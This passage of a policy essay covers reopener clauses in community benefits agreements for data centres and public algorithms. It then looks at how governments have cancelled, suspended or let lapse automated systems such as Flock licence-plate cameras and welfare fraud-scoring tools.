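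Construction by itself would shift power toward the city. Once the developer has spent its money, the building may be worth $100 million where it stands but only $30 million if the developer has to move the equipment. A city that could close the building at will could then demand up to $70 million. The economist Raymond Vernon described host governments doing this to foreign mining companies and called it the "obsolescing bargain". A developer who expects this will not build, or will insist on protection from later rules, as in Lancaster and DeKalb. A reopener clause therefore has to give the community some power after approval, but not so much that no developer will build.

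A duty to negotiate is not enough on its own. Suppose that in the fifth year the backup generators run far more than expected, doing $4 million of harm that a $1 million repair would prevent. Without a reopener, the developer can refuse to make the repair, and the neighbours might have to pay for it themselves. With only a duty to negotiate, the developer can attend every meeting and still refuse. If an arbitrator can order the repair, the developer expects to pay the $1 million anyway and has good reason to agree quickly.

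The remedy also has to match the harm. If neighbours could shut the whole building during the talks, costing the developer $2 million a week, they could demand much more than $4 million. Letting them stop only the extra running of the generators would protect them without giving them that leverage.

### How other contracts reopen

The civil rights organisation NAACP offers communities facing data centres a *Community Benefits Agreement Template* that comes closer to a reopener than Lancaster's agreement does. Under the template, a coalition signs for the community, and a board with a majority of local residents and workers oversees the project for its whole life. The developer pays for an independent study of cumulative environmental effects at least every five years and one of effects on disadvantaged groups at least every three.

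If those studies reveal unanticipated harms, the two sides must negotiate in good faith over how to reduce them. The developer also pays for lawyers and technical advisers whom the community chooses. If the board finds that the developer has not complied, that finding counts as presumptive evidence, which the developer has to disprove. The community can enforce the agreement through arbitration or in court.

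The template does not cover cases where both sides negotiate honestly and still disagree. An arbitrator could punish a developer who refused to meet, but would have no clear standard for choosing the new terms. Another clause suspends permits after persistent violations, which a private contract cannot do unless the authority that issues the permits has agreed.

The template includes a rare limit on what the computers may be used for. The developer must not knowingly keep contracts that materially support immigration detention or mass surveillance programmes "that violate applicable law". If that phrase applies to both activities, the ban covers only programmes that are already illegal.

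The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* recommends automatic renegotiation when a data centre strains the grid, local water supplies change or technology shifts quickly. It cites the Good Neighbor Agreement between the Stillwater mine in Montana and local groups, which the parties have amended several times as the mine's operations and the community's interests changed. This shows that a long-running agreement can change without collapsing. It is weaker evidence for automatic triggers, because a company may amend an agreement willingly, without being required to.

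Indigenous peoples negotiate similar contracts with resource companies, sometimes backed by a right to free, prior and informed consent. Under the 1993 Nunavut Agreement, a land treaty between Inuit and Canada, a major mine needs an impact and benefit agreement before it opens, and that agreement must normally provide for periodic renegotiation. The Qikiqtani Inuit Association signed one for the Mary River iron mine in 2013 and an amended version in 2018.

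Union contracts are the closest parallel to an agreement about a public service's AI system because they cover how an employer uses software on people. Under Hollywood's 2023 contracts, writers can ask to meet with the studios at least twice a year about the studios' use of generative AI. Actors have a stronger right. A producer who wants to use a "synthetic performer" in place of a human must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment. Canada's federal labour law goes further. An employer who plans a technological change that will affect many workers must give 120 days' notice, and the union can ask the labour board for permission to reopen the contract. Unions and employers can agree to opt out of these rules.

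| Contract or law | What allows new talks | What happens if they fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lancaster's agreement | Only the closure of the data centres | The terms stay the same |
| NAACP template | Studies find unexpected harm | Arbitration or court, with no standard for setting new terms |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | The union asks for a meeting | The terms stay the same until the contract ends |
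| Hollywood actors, 2023 | A producer plans to replace a human role with a synthetic performer | The union can claim that the producer did not bargain in good faith |
| Canada Labour Code | An employer plans a major technological change | The employer must wait until the sides agree or the union may lawfully strike |

The Canadian rule is the strongest because the employer must wait to make the change during negotiations, and so has a reason to offer something for the new software. The Hollywood studios had some of the same incentive because the writers' contract lasted less than three years, and they knew they would soon face a union that could strike again. Lancaster's next chance at a fresh agreement is in 2045, and neighbours and benefit claimants cannot strike, so their contracts need a pause on changes or an arbitrator instead.

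### Whether communities should sign at all

Supporters of community benefits agreements argue that communities cannot wait for legislation. The Federation of American Scientists regards the agreements as a useful interim measure because developers are in a hurry and a contract can require more than existing permits do. It wants them renegotiated every five years, and whenever a facility's scope, ownership or energy use changes materially. Brookings has published an article arguing that data centres need such agreements. The World Resources Institute says that private agreements let residents bargain directly when local government fails to protect them, while agreements with a city can rely on its control over land use.

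Texas prevents local governments from requiring community benefits agreements, and Tennessee bars them from making one a condition of state incentives. Residents in those states may therefore have to negotiate alone.

The AI Now Institute, a research group, makes three objections to these agreements in *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements*. The terms bind only one project, so campaigners must start again with the next. A few people can trade away concessions without the agreement of everyone affected, which weakens local organising. Legislation, unlike these agreements, protects all residents. Lancaster provides some evidence on each point.

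The agreement does not cover a fourth data centre in the city, but the council's July 2026 zoning rules do. Residents were divided before the vote. The chamber of commerce, two other business and development groups and the Spanish American Civic Association wrote to the council in support (Lancaster Chamber, 2025). Lancaster Stands Up complained that it saw a version of the agreement only two days before the council voted. Neither side was a party to the agreement, so they were divided because the city negotiated for everyone, and a private coalition could have caused the same problem.

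The objection about legislation is harder to answer. When the city negotiated in 2025, the law offered residents very little, so the agreement was an improvement. Eight months later the city had stricter rules, but the agreement exempted the two sites that residents were worried about. That exemption did more damage than signing a contract did. If the city had kept its power to apply later laws, it could have had both the $20 million and the stricter rules, although the developers might have offered less.

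Local officials who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists said that an agreement should supplement an ordinance, not replace it. The AI Now Institute takes a similar view of contracts, and its *Ensure That CBAs Are Legally Binding and Enforceable* proposes making the commitments a condition of the developer's permit, with substantial penalties. The federation itself advises against an agreement if the developer already has its permits or if officials have refused to disclose information. In those cases, opposition or a moratorium may be a better response.

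Little evidence exists so far on enforcement. Several people the federation interviewed knew of no data centre that had closed, so the clauses on closing one down are untested. Lancaster's remedies date only from late 2025.

### An agreement about a system that scores people

One proposal, *Terms-we-Serve-with* (Rakova, Ma and Shelby, 2022), does deal with the software itself. It would replace the terms of service that a company imposes on its users with an agreement that users help to write. People who might be harmed would be paid to take part, and the agreement would give them a form of veto. It would also set out when the company must retire a model. Disputes would go to mediation built around apology.

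The only example is an invented company, MetaForest, which uses AI to restore forests and changes its agreement only after local communities approve the changes in workshops. Settling in advance when a model must be withdrawn is useful, and most of the contracts described above lack such a provision. But an apology would not replace a claimant's lost rent money, and an understaffed benefits office may not want to share power as MetaForest does.

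Claimants also have less to trade than a data centre's neighbours, because no planning vote depends on them. In the imaginary town, a score flags 500 of the 5,000 claimants, and 380 of those flagged are honest. A claimants' association there could offer to help test the score and promise not to challenge its design in court while the office keeps its side of the agreement. Each claimant would keep the right to appeal a decision. To stop a few people from trading away everyone's interests, the office could post a ballot to all 5,000 claimants, and the agreement would take effect only if a majority of voters accepted it.

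The agreement itself would need at least five clauses on reopening, which might read as follows:

1. **Triggering events.** Any party may reopen this agreement when the office proposes a new use for the score, when the supplier replaces the model, when another company buys the supplier, or when checks find that more than 80% of flagged claimants are honest. Any party may also reopen it every two years.
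2. **Duty to bargain.** Within 14 days of a request, the office and the supplier meet the association. They bring the records it needs and answer each proposal in writing, with reasons. The talks last no longer than 45 days.
3. **Interim suspension.** The office does not make a disputed change until the talks and any arbitration have ended. If the dispute is about harm that has already begun, no flag may stop a payment in the meantime, but officials may still use the score to decide which files to read first.
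4. **Arbitration.** If the talks fail, each side submits one final proposal, and an independent arbitrator chooses between them within 30 days. The chosen terms take effect 30 days later unless the council rejects them in a public vote.
5. **Independent advice.** The council pays £15,000 a year into an account that the association controls, for lawyers and technical experts whom it selects. The association publishes what it spends but not the advice it receives.

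The supplier also has to sign the agreement, and its contract with the council needs matching terms. Otherwise the supplier could replace the model in a routine update without any obligation to the claimants.

The error threshold is unreliable in small samples. The score's usual error rate is 76%. If officials check only 100 flags, the error rate in that sample will exceed 80% about one time in seven even if the score has not changed, and the office will face needless talks. If they check 400, which is most of a year's flags, the risk falls to about one in forty.

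Making the arbitrator choose one whole proposal discourages extreme demands, since an unreasonable offer is likely to lose. Major League Baseball settles some players' salaries this way. The council gets a vote because a public body generally should not hand its decisions about benefits to a private arbitrator. It can overrule the result, but councillors must do so openly and by a deadline. If they do nothing, the new terms apply.

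Suppose the office wants to connect the score to the payment system so that a flag stops someone's money. It notifies the association and holds the change until the process ends, which takes 119 days if each stage lasts as long as the clauses allow. On the earlier figures, the change would cost honest claimants £228,000, so they have a strong case for keeping payments running until an official has read the file. If the office has a good reason for the change, the town goes without any benefits during the delay.

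The £15,000 is about 6% of the £240,000 that the town recovers by using the score. It would not pay for a long lawsuit, but it could pay for a statistician to check the error figures and a lawyer to prepare the final proposal. Without it, the association would have to rely on volunteers to face the office's staff and the supplier's experts, as San Diego's privacy board did.

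## How public bodies have ended automated systems

The claimants in the imaginary town might use every clause of their agreement and still want the fraud score gone. Public bodies have ended dozens of automated systems. Some of these bodies made a decision that would be hard to reverse, while others only stopped paying for a product.

### Cancelling, suspending, lapsing and quietly stopping

Mountain View's police chief suspended the city's license plate readers in February 2026, and three weeks later the council ended the contract for them early.

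A public body can end a system by letting its contract expire. The mayor of Bloomington, Indiana, announced in April 2026 that the city's contract for Flock plate readers had expired on 5 March, and that the city had chosen not to renew it after months of evaluation (City of Bloomington, 2026). In San Marcos, Texas, the council split evenly over renewal, so the city let its Flock contract run out. It then began looking for another supplier of the same kind of camera, according to the San Marcos Record's *City declines Flock Safety renewal*.

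An automated system can keep running after its contract expires unless someone switches it off. Cleveland's contract with Flock expired on 29 June 2026, but the cameras kept running, according to Axios' *Cleveland's final vote on Flock* (2026). A council committee rejected an extension, then changed its mind. In mid-July the full council voted 9–6 to extend the contract for six months, with several new privacy protections, according to WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026). By then, the police had been using the cameras without a current contract for about two weeks.

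Staff can also stop using a system without telling anyone outside the organisation. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, surveyed people who build and manage AI. One described a chatbot for applicants to a public assistance programme. The organisation abandoned it at the deployment stage but might return to it if staff had more time.

| Route | What ends | What it takes to start again |
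| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelling | The contract or the permission, before its end date | A new contract or a new approval |
| Suspending | Use only | An order from whoever suspended it |
| Lapsing | The contract, on its end date | A new contract, perhaps with another supplier |
| Quiet abandonment | Use, with no public decision | Often only staff time |

### The Data Justice Lab's 61 systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab identified 61 automated systems that governments had cancelled or paused (*Automating Public Services*, 2022). They asked researchers and campaigners in several countries for examples and searched news reports and government documents, finishing in September 2020. They then closely studied 12 cases in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

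North America accounts for 33 of the systems, the United Kingdom for 10, the rest of Europe for 11, and Australia and New Zealand for 7. Policing and the courts account for 32, welfare and benefit fraud for 12, child protection for 5, and education for 4. The other 8 are in immigration, finance, border control, health and city management.

Only 31 of the 61 cases on the list were systems that an agency had put into full use. Another 18 were bans or moratoriums that a public body adopted in advance, mostly on facial recognition, although some of the police forces covered may already have tried the technology. Agencies dropped nine more systems after a pilot and three during development. So about half of the list concerns refusing a system before full use, which is easier than giving up one already in use.

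The researchers also recorded what contributed to each decision.

| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
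| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| The company withdrew the product | 3 | 5% |

These counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so the table does not rank causes. For a single system, a newspaper may have exposed a fault, campaigners may have protested about it, and the agency may then have admitted it. An agency facing a lawsuit also has a reason to say that its system worked poorly rather than unfairly.

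The 19 cases of "legal action" include legislation as well as legal challenges. In nine, city councils passed laws against facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten were legal challenges, of which eight succeeded, one was undecided, and one ended early because the agency stopped using the system.

For the 31 systems already in use, outside pressure mattered more. Critical press coverage contributed to 17 of these cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge contributed to 18. Agencies kept using some of these systems long after the problems were known. Australia's automated debt scheme, known as Robodebt, sent thousands of wrong repayment demands and made people on benefits prove they owed nothing. It ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and lawsuits. Michigan used a faulty fraud-detection system for two years, until federal pressure and a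 federal lawsuit ended it. In 2017 the state legislature passed a law requiring people to make fraud decisions, which stops the agency from simply buying a replacement.

In Indiana, a state system denied thousands of people food stamps, health cover and other benefits. Redden and colleagues report that the contract still bound the state after the system failed, and that the state and the contractor sued each other. This is the leaving cost from the earlier worked example, but for a whole state.

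The cancellation rate is unknown because most governments publish no register of the systems they use. The 61 cancellations would be about one in ten if the countries in the study had 600 systems, and about one in a hundred if they had 6,000. A cancelled system tends to leave a court ruling, a council vote or a news story, while one still in use may leave nothing that a researcher can find. Systems abandoned quietly are just as hard to find, so the study undercounts cancellations by an unknown amount.

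When an agency keeps an inventory of its AI systems, researchers can calculate the share it has ended. When the US federal deadline for high-impact AI passed in April 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs had 90 such uses in service and had retired or pulled back four, or about 4%. This figure covers only one department at one deadline.

### From discovery to decision

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studies 40 campaigns against public and commercial algorithms. In 24 cases the owner had given up the algorithm in at least one place, and in the other 16 it was still in use. Including failed campaigns makes it possible to compare them with successful ones.

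They found six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

1. **Discovery.** Outsiders learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before a published report made it known.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics collect evidence by testing the system or requesting records. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers asked home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, to estimate what a proposed algorithm would do to their care.
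3. **Dissemination.** Critics take the evidence to the press, to social media or to the street.
4. **Dialogue.** The owner denies the problem, accepts it or ignores it.
5. **Decision.** The owner repairs the system, keeps it or drops it, or a court or legislature decides instead.
6. **Death.** The owner stops using the system and has to deal with decisions it has already influenced.

Most public bodies that dropped a system did so by choice, and publicity could prompt them to act quickly. Oregon's child welfare department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation and a US senator asked about racial bias.

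Ending a system through the courts took much longer. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, and one of them wrote to the state to ask it to turn the system off. The state did so three years later, after a court ruled the algorithm invalid. In a similar case in Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement.

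Algorithms that organisations used on people who did not know about them lasted longer than consumer products, whose users could see something was wrong. Algorithms that other processes relied on were also harder to drop than a separate product such as a chatbot. After courts ruled against benefit algorithms, officials had to work out in a hurry how to assess people without them. This fits the earlier account of why systems are hard to leave, and is a good reason to write an exit plan before buying one.

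The comparisons are qualitative. Johnson and colleagues searched in English and chose cases from several fields that had enough public documents to build a timeline. They stopped when new cases no longer suggested new themes. A campaign that nobody reported could not enter the study, so their 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for campaigns, just as the Data Justice Lab's 61 is not a cancellation rate.

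### Reasons that rarely reach the press

Public sources over-represent scandals. Chappidi and Singh tested this by comparing two kinds of evidence. They first searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and found 91 in which somebody had abandoned a system, 77 of them after deployment. Ethical concerns such as bias or surveillance contributed to 81 of the 91 cases. Poor performance contributed to 23, and a lack of money, staff or computing power contributed to only four.

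In one survey, 28 practitioners described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five more that they thought should have been. Ethical concerns came up in only three of these 17 cases, compared with 14 for technical problems, nine for lack of resources and nine for organisational problems such as changing priorities.

The survey is very small and its participants volunteered, so the proportions mean little, but the contrast is too large to ignore. A database of incidents naturally contains systems that caused harm, while people inside an organisation see the projects that ended because data was missing or a manager left. But most of the abandoned projects in the survey never reached the public, so scandals are still the best evidence on systems that a service already depends on.

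Chappidi and Singh also took cases off their list if the owner had only updated the system or had later brought it back. A news report that an agency has scrapped its algorithm may soon be out of date.

### Welfare tools in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch state used SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag people for possible fraud, from 2014 until 2020, when a court ruled that the law behind it breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

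From 2017 Rotterdam used its own model to rank people on benefits and choose whom to investigate for fraud. The city's audit office criticised the model in 2021, and the city stopped using it that year without a lawsuit. In 2023 journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, who had obtained the model, reported that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. This was the most detailed public evidence about the model, but it came out after the city's decision, so the auditors had more influence on that decision than the press did.

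Amsterdam tried to build a fairer tool, Smart Check, to pick out benefit applications that deserved a closer look. The city left nationality and gender out of the model's inputs, hired consultants, tested for bias and adjusted the model when it found some. It also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes and represents people on benefits. The council opposed the project for treating people who needed help as suspects, but the city went ahead with a pilot in 2023.

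A joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw (2025) reported that the model was no better than caseworkers in the pilot at finding applications that warranted investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot that November.

Amsterdam's officials did much of what advocates of responsible AI recommend, and they stopped Smart Check because its results were poor. If the model had outperformed the caseworkers without measurable bias, the city would probably have put it into use, even though the Participation Council's objection would have been just as strong. The parents who objected to Allegheny County's tool were in the same position as the council.

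Redden and colleagues list several British examples. The London borough of Hackney worked from 2015 to 2019 on a system to identify children who might need help, but said it had not delivered the expected benefits. Several councils gave up "risk-based verification" between 2013 and 2020. This software sorted housing benefit claims by risk, and people with high scores had to supply more proof. North Tyneside dropped its version after the software labelled low-risk claims as high-risk and delayed people's payments.

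The practical reasons these councils gave were probably sincere. Each tool handled one step of a larger process, and officials still knew how to do that step themselves, so stopping was easy. Australia and Michigan, by contrast, had automated whole categories of decisions.

### Austin and Columbus

Austin, Texas, approved a contract for Flock's license plate readers about two years before it came up for renewal in 2025. A few days before the scheduled vote, auditors reported that more than 20% of searches lacked a proper reason, which violated police policy. They also found that the contract allowed Flock to keep data for longer than the council had permitted. More than 30 community groups campaigned against renewal, and the city let the contract end, according to EFF. The director of EFF's local affiliate said the campaigners still did not seem to have the votes on Monday of that week.

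EFF was on the winning side and may overrate the campaign's influence. But the timing suggests that the audit changed some votes, since the opponents had lost in the same city two years earlier. Austin's police still use plate readers from another company, Axon.

The city council of Columbus, Ohio, approved its current Flock contract on 9 December 2024 at the request of Mayor Andrew Ginther's administration. In July 2026 police published an audit requested by councilmember Emmanuel Remy. It found that up to 15,577 of almost 20 million searches of the network had a possible link to immigration enforcement, and that a Columbus officer had made only one of those. Ginther responded by ending statewide sharing, according to WYSU's *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (2026). In late August he announced more restrictions and cancelled 11 new cameras. Up to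 that point the city was renegotiating the contract.

A USA Today database showed that one Columbus officer had searched for a single vehicle more than 200 times. Police said they did not believe the searches were part of any investigation. On 3 September Mayor Ginther, who had defended the city's Flock license plate cameras, suspended their use, according to WYSU's *Ginther suspends Columbus' use of Flock license plate cameras* (2026). The next day police began covering all 65 with black plastic bags. Dozens of other cameras in the area, owned by Ohio State University, the state transport department and other bodies, stayed uncovered, according to WYSU's *Columbus begins covering up the city's 65 Flock cameras* (2026).

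The searches dated from 2024, so the officer probably made most of them before the council approved the contract that December. The 2026 police audit also missed them. Its reported findings concerned immigration, and checking for searches that mention immigration would not reveal that an officer kept looking up the same plate.

Ginther said he would fight "like hell" to keep the cameras, but on better terms. He wanted police to delete records after seven days instead of 30, control all outside access, and have an independent analyst review searches regularly. The council president, Shannon Hardin, who is running against Ginther for mayor in 2027, said Flock had lost the public's trust. Remy missed his own end-of-September deadline for introducing legislation on the cameras, according to Geniusz (2026) in *Columbus City Council will not introduce legislation on Flock cameras*.

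After more allegations, a second Columbus officer came under investigation, the county sheriff suspended a deputy for a month, and two officers in neighbouring Reynoldsburg resigned, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026). On 2 December, Hardin announced that the council would not consider renewing the contract, which will end on 25 December (Shillcock, *Columbus will not renew Flock camera contract after reported misuse*, 2026).

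Columbus's council was able to end the contract without passing anything because a majority of members had said they would not vote for renewal. If the contract had run until 2028, Ginther could have lifted his own suspension once he had his safeguards, and opponents would have needed to pass legislation, which they had already been slow to draft. But ending the contract this way left no vote showing where each member stood, and the council has not ruled out plate readers in general. Ginther says the city could consider the technology again after an independent audit and with "the right partner".

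### How many cities have dropped Flock

Counts of localities leaving Flock vary widely. The American Civil Liberties Union counted more than 55 in the year to July 2026 (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*). The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 (TechSpot, 2026, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*).

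*Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) describes the entries in Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* as terminated contracts. But the tracker, which volunteers help maintain, also includes suspensions, as does DeFlock's count. Its dates are those of a vote, an announcement or a news report, not the day the cameras were turned off.

The figure of 214 is an upper limit for withdrawals up to the end of August, and it is already out of date. More than 4,600 outside agencies searched Bridgewater's five cameras in one year, which suggests that fewer than one in twenty of Flock's police users had left or paused. The comparison is rough, because some agencies search the network without owning cameras, and a city and its police department may count separately. Withdrawals surged in August, but most places with Flock cameras still had them at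 the end of the month.

### A disclosure, a deadline and enough votes

Several of these systems ended after an outsider or an auditor revealed something, shortly before a date on which somebody had to decide.

| Place | What came to light | When a decision was due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin, 2025 | Auditors found that over 20% of searches lacked a proper reason | A renewal vote days later | Contract ended |
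| Amsterdam, 2023 | The city's own figures showed no gain over caseworkers | The end of the pilot | Pilot ended |
| Mountain View, 2026 | Police and a newspaper exposed unapproved searches | No fixed date | Contract ended within weeks |
| Columbus, 2026 | USA Today exposed one officer's repeated searches | Contract expiry on 25 December | No renewal |
| New York City, 2024–26 | Journalists exposed illegal advice from the chatbot | No fixed date | New mayor planned to close it |

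San Diego also fits, since news about police tracking their own officer broke four days before the council's review.

New York is the best example of a disclosure that came with no deadline for action. The Markup first reported the city chatbot's illegal advice in March 2024, but Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot and kept it online. It was still online 22 months later, when the evidence had hardly changed but a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings.

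A council whose members agree can cancel a contract at any meeting without waiting for a deadline, as in Mountain View, where the police chief had already told residents that he no longer trusted the arrangement. A deadline matters most when officials disagree, as in Columbus, because supporters must then find a majority to continue.

A contract deadline is not enough to end a system either. In Cleveland the contract for license plate readers had expired and a grassroots campaign wanted them removed, but police, many East Side clergy and most East Side councilmembers wanted to keep them. One of those councilmembers, Michael Polensek, said the city could not let its readers "go dark". The opponents lost by three votes. In Denver the council voted 12–0 against extending a Flock contract, but the mayor's office said it would continue the pilot anyway, according to Axios' *Denver's controversial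 license plate reader extension rejected* (2025).

These cases are too few to establish that the combination causes withdrawals, and they were chosen because they ended that way. A proper test would take every plate-reader contract up for renewal in one year and compare the cities where somebody had just revealed misuse with those where nobody had. Contract dates and news reports are public, so a researcher could do this. I expect that a disclosure would make a city much more likely to end its contract, but that the number of council members who already opposed the system would matter more.

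Auditors, reporters with public records and, in Amsterdam, the city's own analysts made the disclosures. The drivers and claimants whom the systems affected almost never had access to the evidence. Redden and colleagues found that the public often first learned that a system existed from press reports, and they recommend public registers for that reason. A city that wants each renewal to be a real decision could publish its search logs a few months beforehand.

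### What happened to the services afterwards

Almost nobody has measured whether a service got better or worse after it stopped using a system. The studies describe how systems ended, and the news reports mostly don't cover what happened after the vote. Chappidi and Singh name the effects of removing AI systems as a subject for future research.

Before the suspension, Columbus police said that removing the city's Flock cameras would mean solving fewer crimes, according to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026). The city can now test that prediction, because the cameras have been off since early September.

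In an invented example, a large city has 4,000 vehicle thefts a year and solves 480 of them with the cameras. Chance alone would make the difference between two such years vary by about 28 cases. If the city solved only 420 in the first year without cameras, the drop of 60 would be more than twice that and hard to attribute to chance. A big city can learn in a year what would take the small town described earlier almost a decade. It would still have to compare itself with similar cities that kept their cameras, in case thieves' behavior or police staffing had changed everywhere.

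Such a comparison is unusually practical for August 2026, when dozens of places stopped using the cameras at nearly the same time. Researchers would need the date each city's cameras were actually switched off, which the trackers do not record. They would also have to allow for cameras that other bodies still run nearby, as in Columbus.

Welfare systems would call for different measures, such as how long people wait for a decision and how many fraud accusations fail on appeal. Michigan could have collected both when it went back to having people decide fraud cases.

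Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm after deploying it did not reconsider its past decisions. Companies did not review rejected job applications, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. There were exceptions. British exam boards replaced every grade that an algorithm had adjusted in 2020 with the teachers' assessments. Idaho agreed to restore the care budgets that its algorithm had cut, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefit fraud.

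A claimant might want more from a withdrawal than an end to the system. In the same vote, a council could order the agency to find everyone the system had flagged, tell them, and decide their cases again. The agency cannot do this if it has deleted the scores along with the software, so the order has to come before the deletion. In Arkansas, the state paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut. Hundreds of others with similar cuts received no compensation, and the organisation that developed the algorithm paid nothing.

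## When a withdrawal is overruled, evaded or followed by a replacement

Correcting past decisions is only one part of ending a system properly. A withdrawal is complete when five conditions hold:

1. Use stops. Staff no longer run the system or act on its results, and they do not get the same results through another agency's account.
2. The equipment goes, or at least can no longer record.
3. The agency gets back the records it needs, and the supplier deletes the rest.
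4. Other agencies lose their access.
5. People whom the system has already harmed have a remedy, such as a corrected decision or compensation.

A city can check the first four within weeks. The fifth may take years, but that is no reason to delay the others. It can also conflict with the third, because people need the records to prove what happened to them. One solution is to bar the police from those records for a fixed period, so that only courts and the people recorded can request them.

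### Denver's unanimous vote

Denver had 111 Flock cameras at 70 intersections, put up in 2024 for an eight-month pilot. In May 2025 the council voted 12–0 against a two-year, $666,000 extension, but the cameras ran for almost eleven more months.

In May, the Denver council refused to buy two more years of Flock's license plate reader service, but it did not order the police to stop using it. The mayor, Mike Johnston, did not exactly defy the council. He had already withdrawn his support for the proposal, as Axios reported, and his office asked members to vote it down, according to Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers*.

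Johnston could still legally extend the contract without the council's approval. Denver's council must approve contracts that reach $500,000, and in August he signed an extension for $498,500, Westword reported. In October he announced another, to the end of March 2026, at no cost. If the threshold had applied to the city's total payments to Flock for the same cameras, any earlier payment of $1,500 or more would have brought the August extension before the council. Even that rule would not apply to a free extension. EFF (2025) describes the same gap in free trials, which let police departments avoid the normal purchasing process until buying the technology looks like continuing to use it.

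Johnston defended the extensions by citing 352 arrests and 250 recovered stolen vehicles, but he did not estimate how many of these police would have achieved without the cameras. He later told The Denver Gazette that he had not wanted to shut off access while the city looked for a new partner. He also promised safeguards, including a $100,000 penalty for each time Flock shared Denver's data with a federal agency. In January 2026 the city still had no signed contract containing them, according to Hoodline's *Denver's license plate spy cameras keep rolling without a signed deal* (2026).

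CBS News' *Denver City Council seeks to block Flock cameras contract* reported that nine of the thirteen council members had asked the city auditor, Tim O'Brien, not to sign the October extension. In February he refused to sign it. He told CBS News that 80% of those with access to the data worked outside Denver's public safety department. The mayor's office replied that the contract had taken effect when Mayor Johnston signed it, and that the auditor's job was to check approvals, paperwork and budget. O'Brien read the city charter as letting him refuse a contract that exposed the city to liability. The cameras kept running during the dispute.

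Days later Johnston dropped Flock and chose Axon, which already supplied the police with body cameras. On 31 March the council voted 7 to 6 to approve a one-year, $150,000 contract for 50 cameras, and Flock's cameras came down the same day, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026).

The new terms are better for drivers than the ones the council rejected. Denver has fewer than half as many cameras, Axon deletes records after 21 days instead of 30, the city owns the data, and Axon may not train AI on it. The mayor said Axon has no national search feature and will not share data outside Colorado, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock* (2026). Police kept the Flock records they were using in active investigations and let the rest expire after 30 days.

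The fifth condition is unmet. The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal campaign group, describes several cases of plate-reader misuse. In one, police in Columbine Valley, near Denver, accused a Denver woman of stealing a package, and she had to prove her innocence. The promised $100,000 penalty would not have helped someone like her, because it was part of a contract between Flock and the city. A state bill to restrict the readers failed in April 2026.

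EFF counted Denver among at least 23 places that had "fully ended, cancelled, or rejected" Flock programmes in 2025, but Denver's cameras were still recording at the end of that year. Under an ordinance like San Diego's, which requires the council's permission for use itself, Denver's council could have ended the use regardless of the contract's price.

### Laws that override a local decision

A state can take the decision away from a city. Since 1 January 2026, Texas law has overridden any "ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" that a local government adopts about the use of AI systems (Texas Legislature, 2025). The clause makes no exception for software the local government itself uses.

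Austin has nevertheless adopted rules that require officials to explain future surveillance technology in public, according to *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers*, a report by the consultancy Strategic Partnerships. A supplier could argue that state law voids these rules wherever the technology uses AI. Austin could answer that it is deciding how to spend its own money, not regulating AI. A Texas city's safest option is probably to let a contract lapse, because that needs no ordinance.

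The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) allows government, including cities, towns and counties, to restrict the lawful private use of "computational resources" only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A Montana city could still switch off its own cameras, but it would have more trouble limiting a private network that passes alerts to its police, which is how facial recognition spread in New Orleans.

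The Local Solutions Support Center, which tracks state interference with local government, counted 12 AI bills of this general kind in nine states by late April 2026 (*State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*, 2026). Two were advancing, in Arizona and New Hampshire, and four had failed. Some of the 12 concern foreign AI and would not stop a city from dropping a system.

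National measures have so far targeted the states. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 calls for overriding certain state AI laws but exempts a state's rules on its own use of AI, including by police, as Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* explains. The Great American AI Act, still a draft in Congress in July 2026, would go further. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thinks that, as written, its sweeping override of state AI laws would make it do more harm than good.

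State law can also help a city withdraw. In August 2025, Illinois's Secretary of State announced that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection search Illinois cameras, which state law forbids, and Evanston ordered its cameras turned off.

### Cameras that came back

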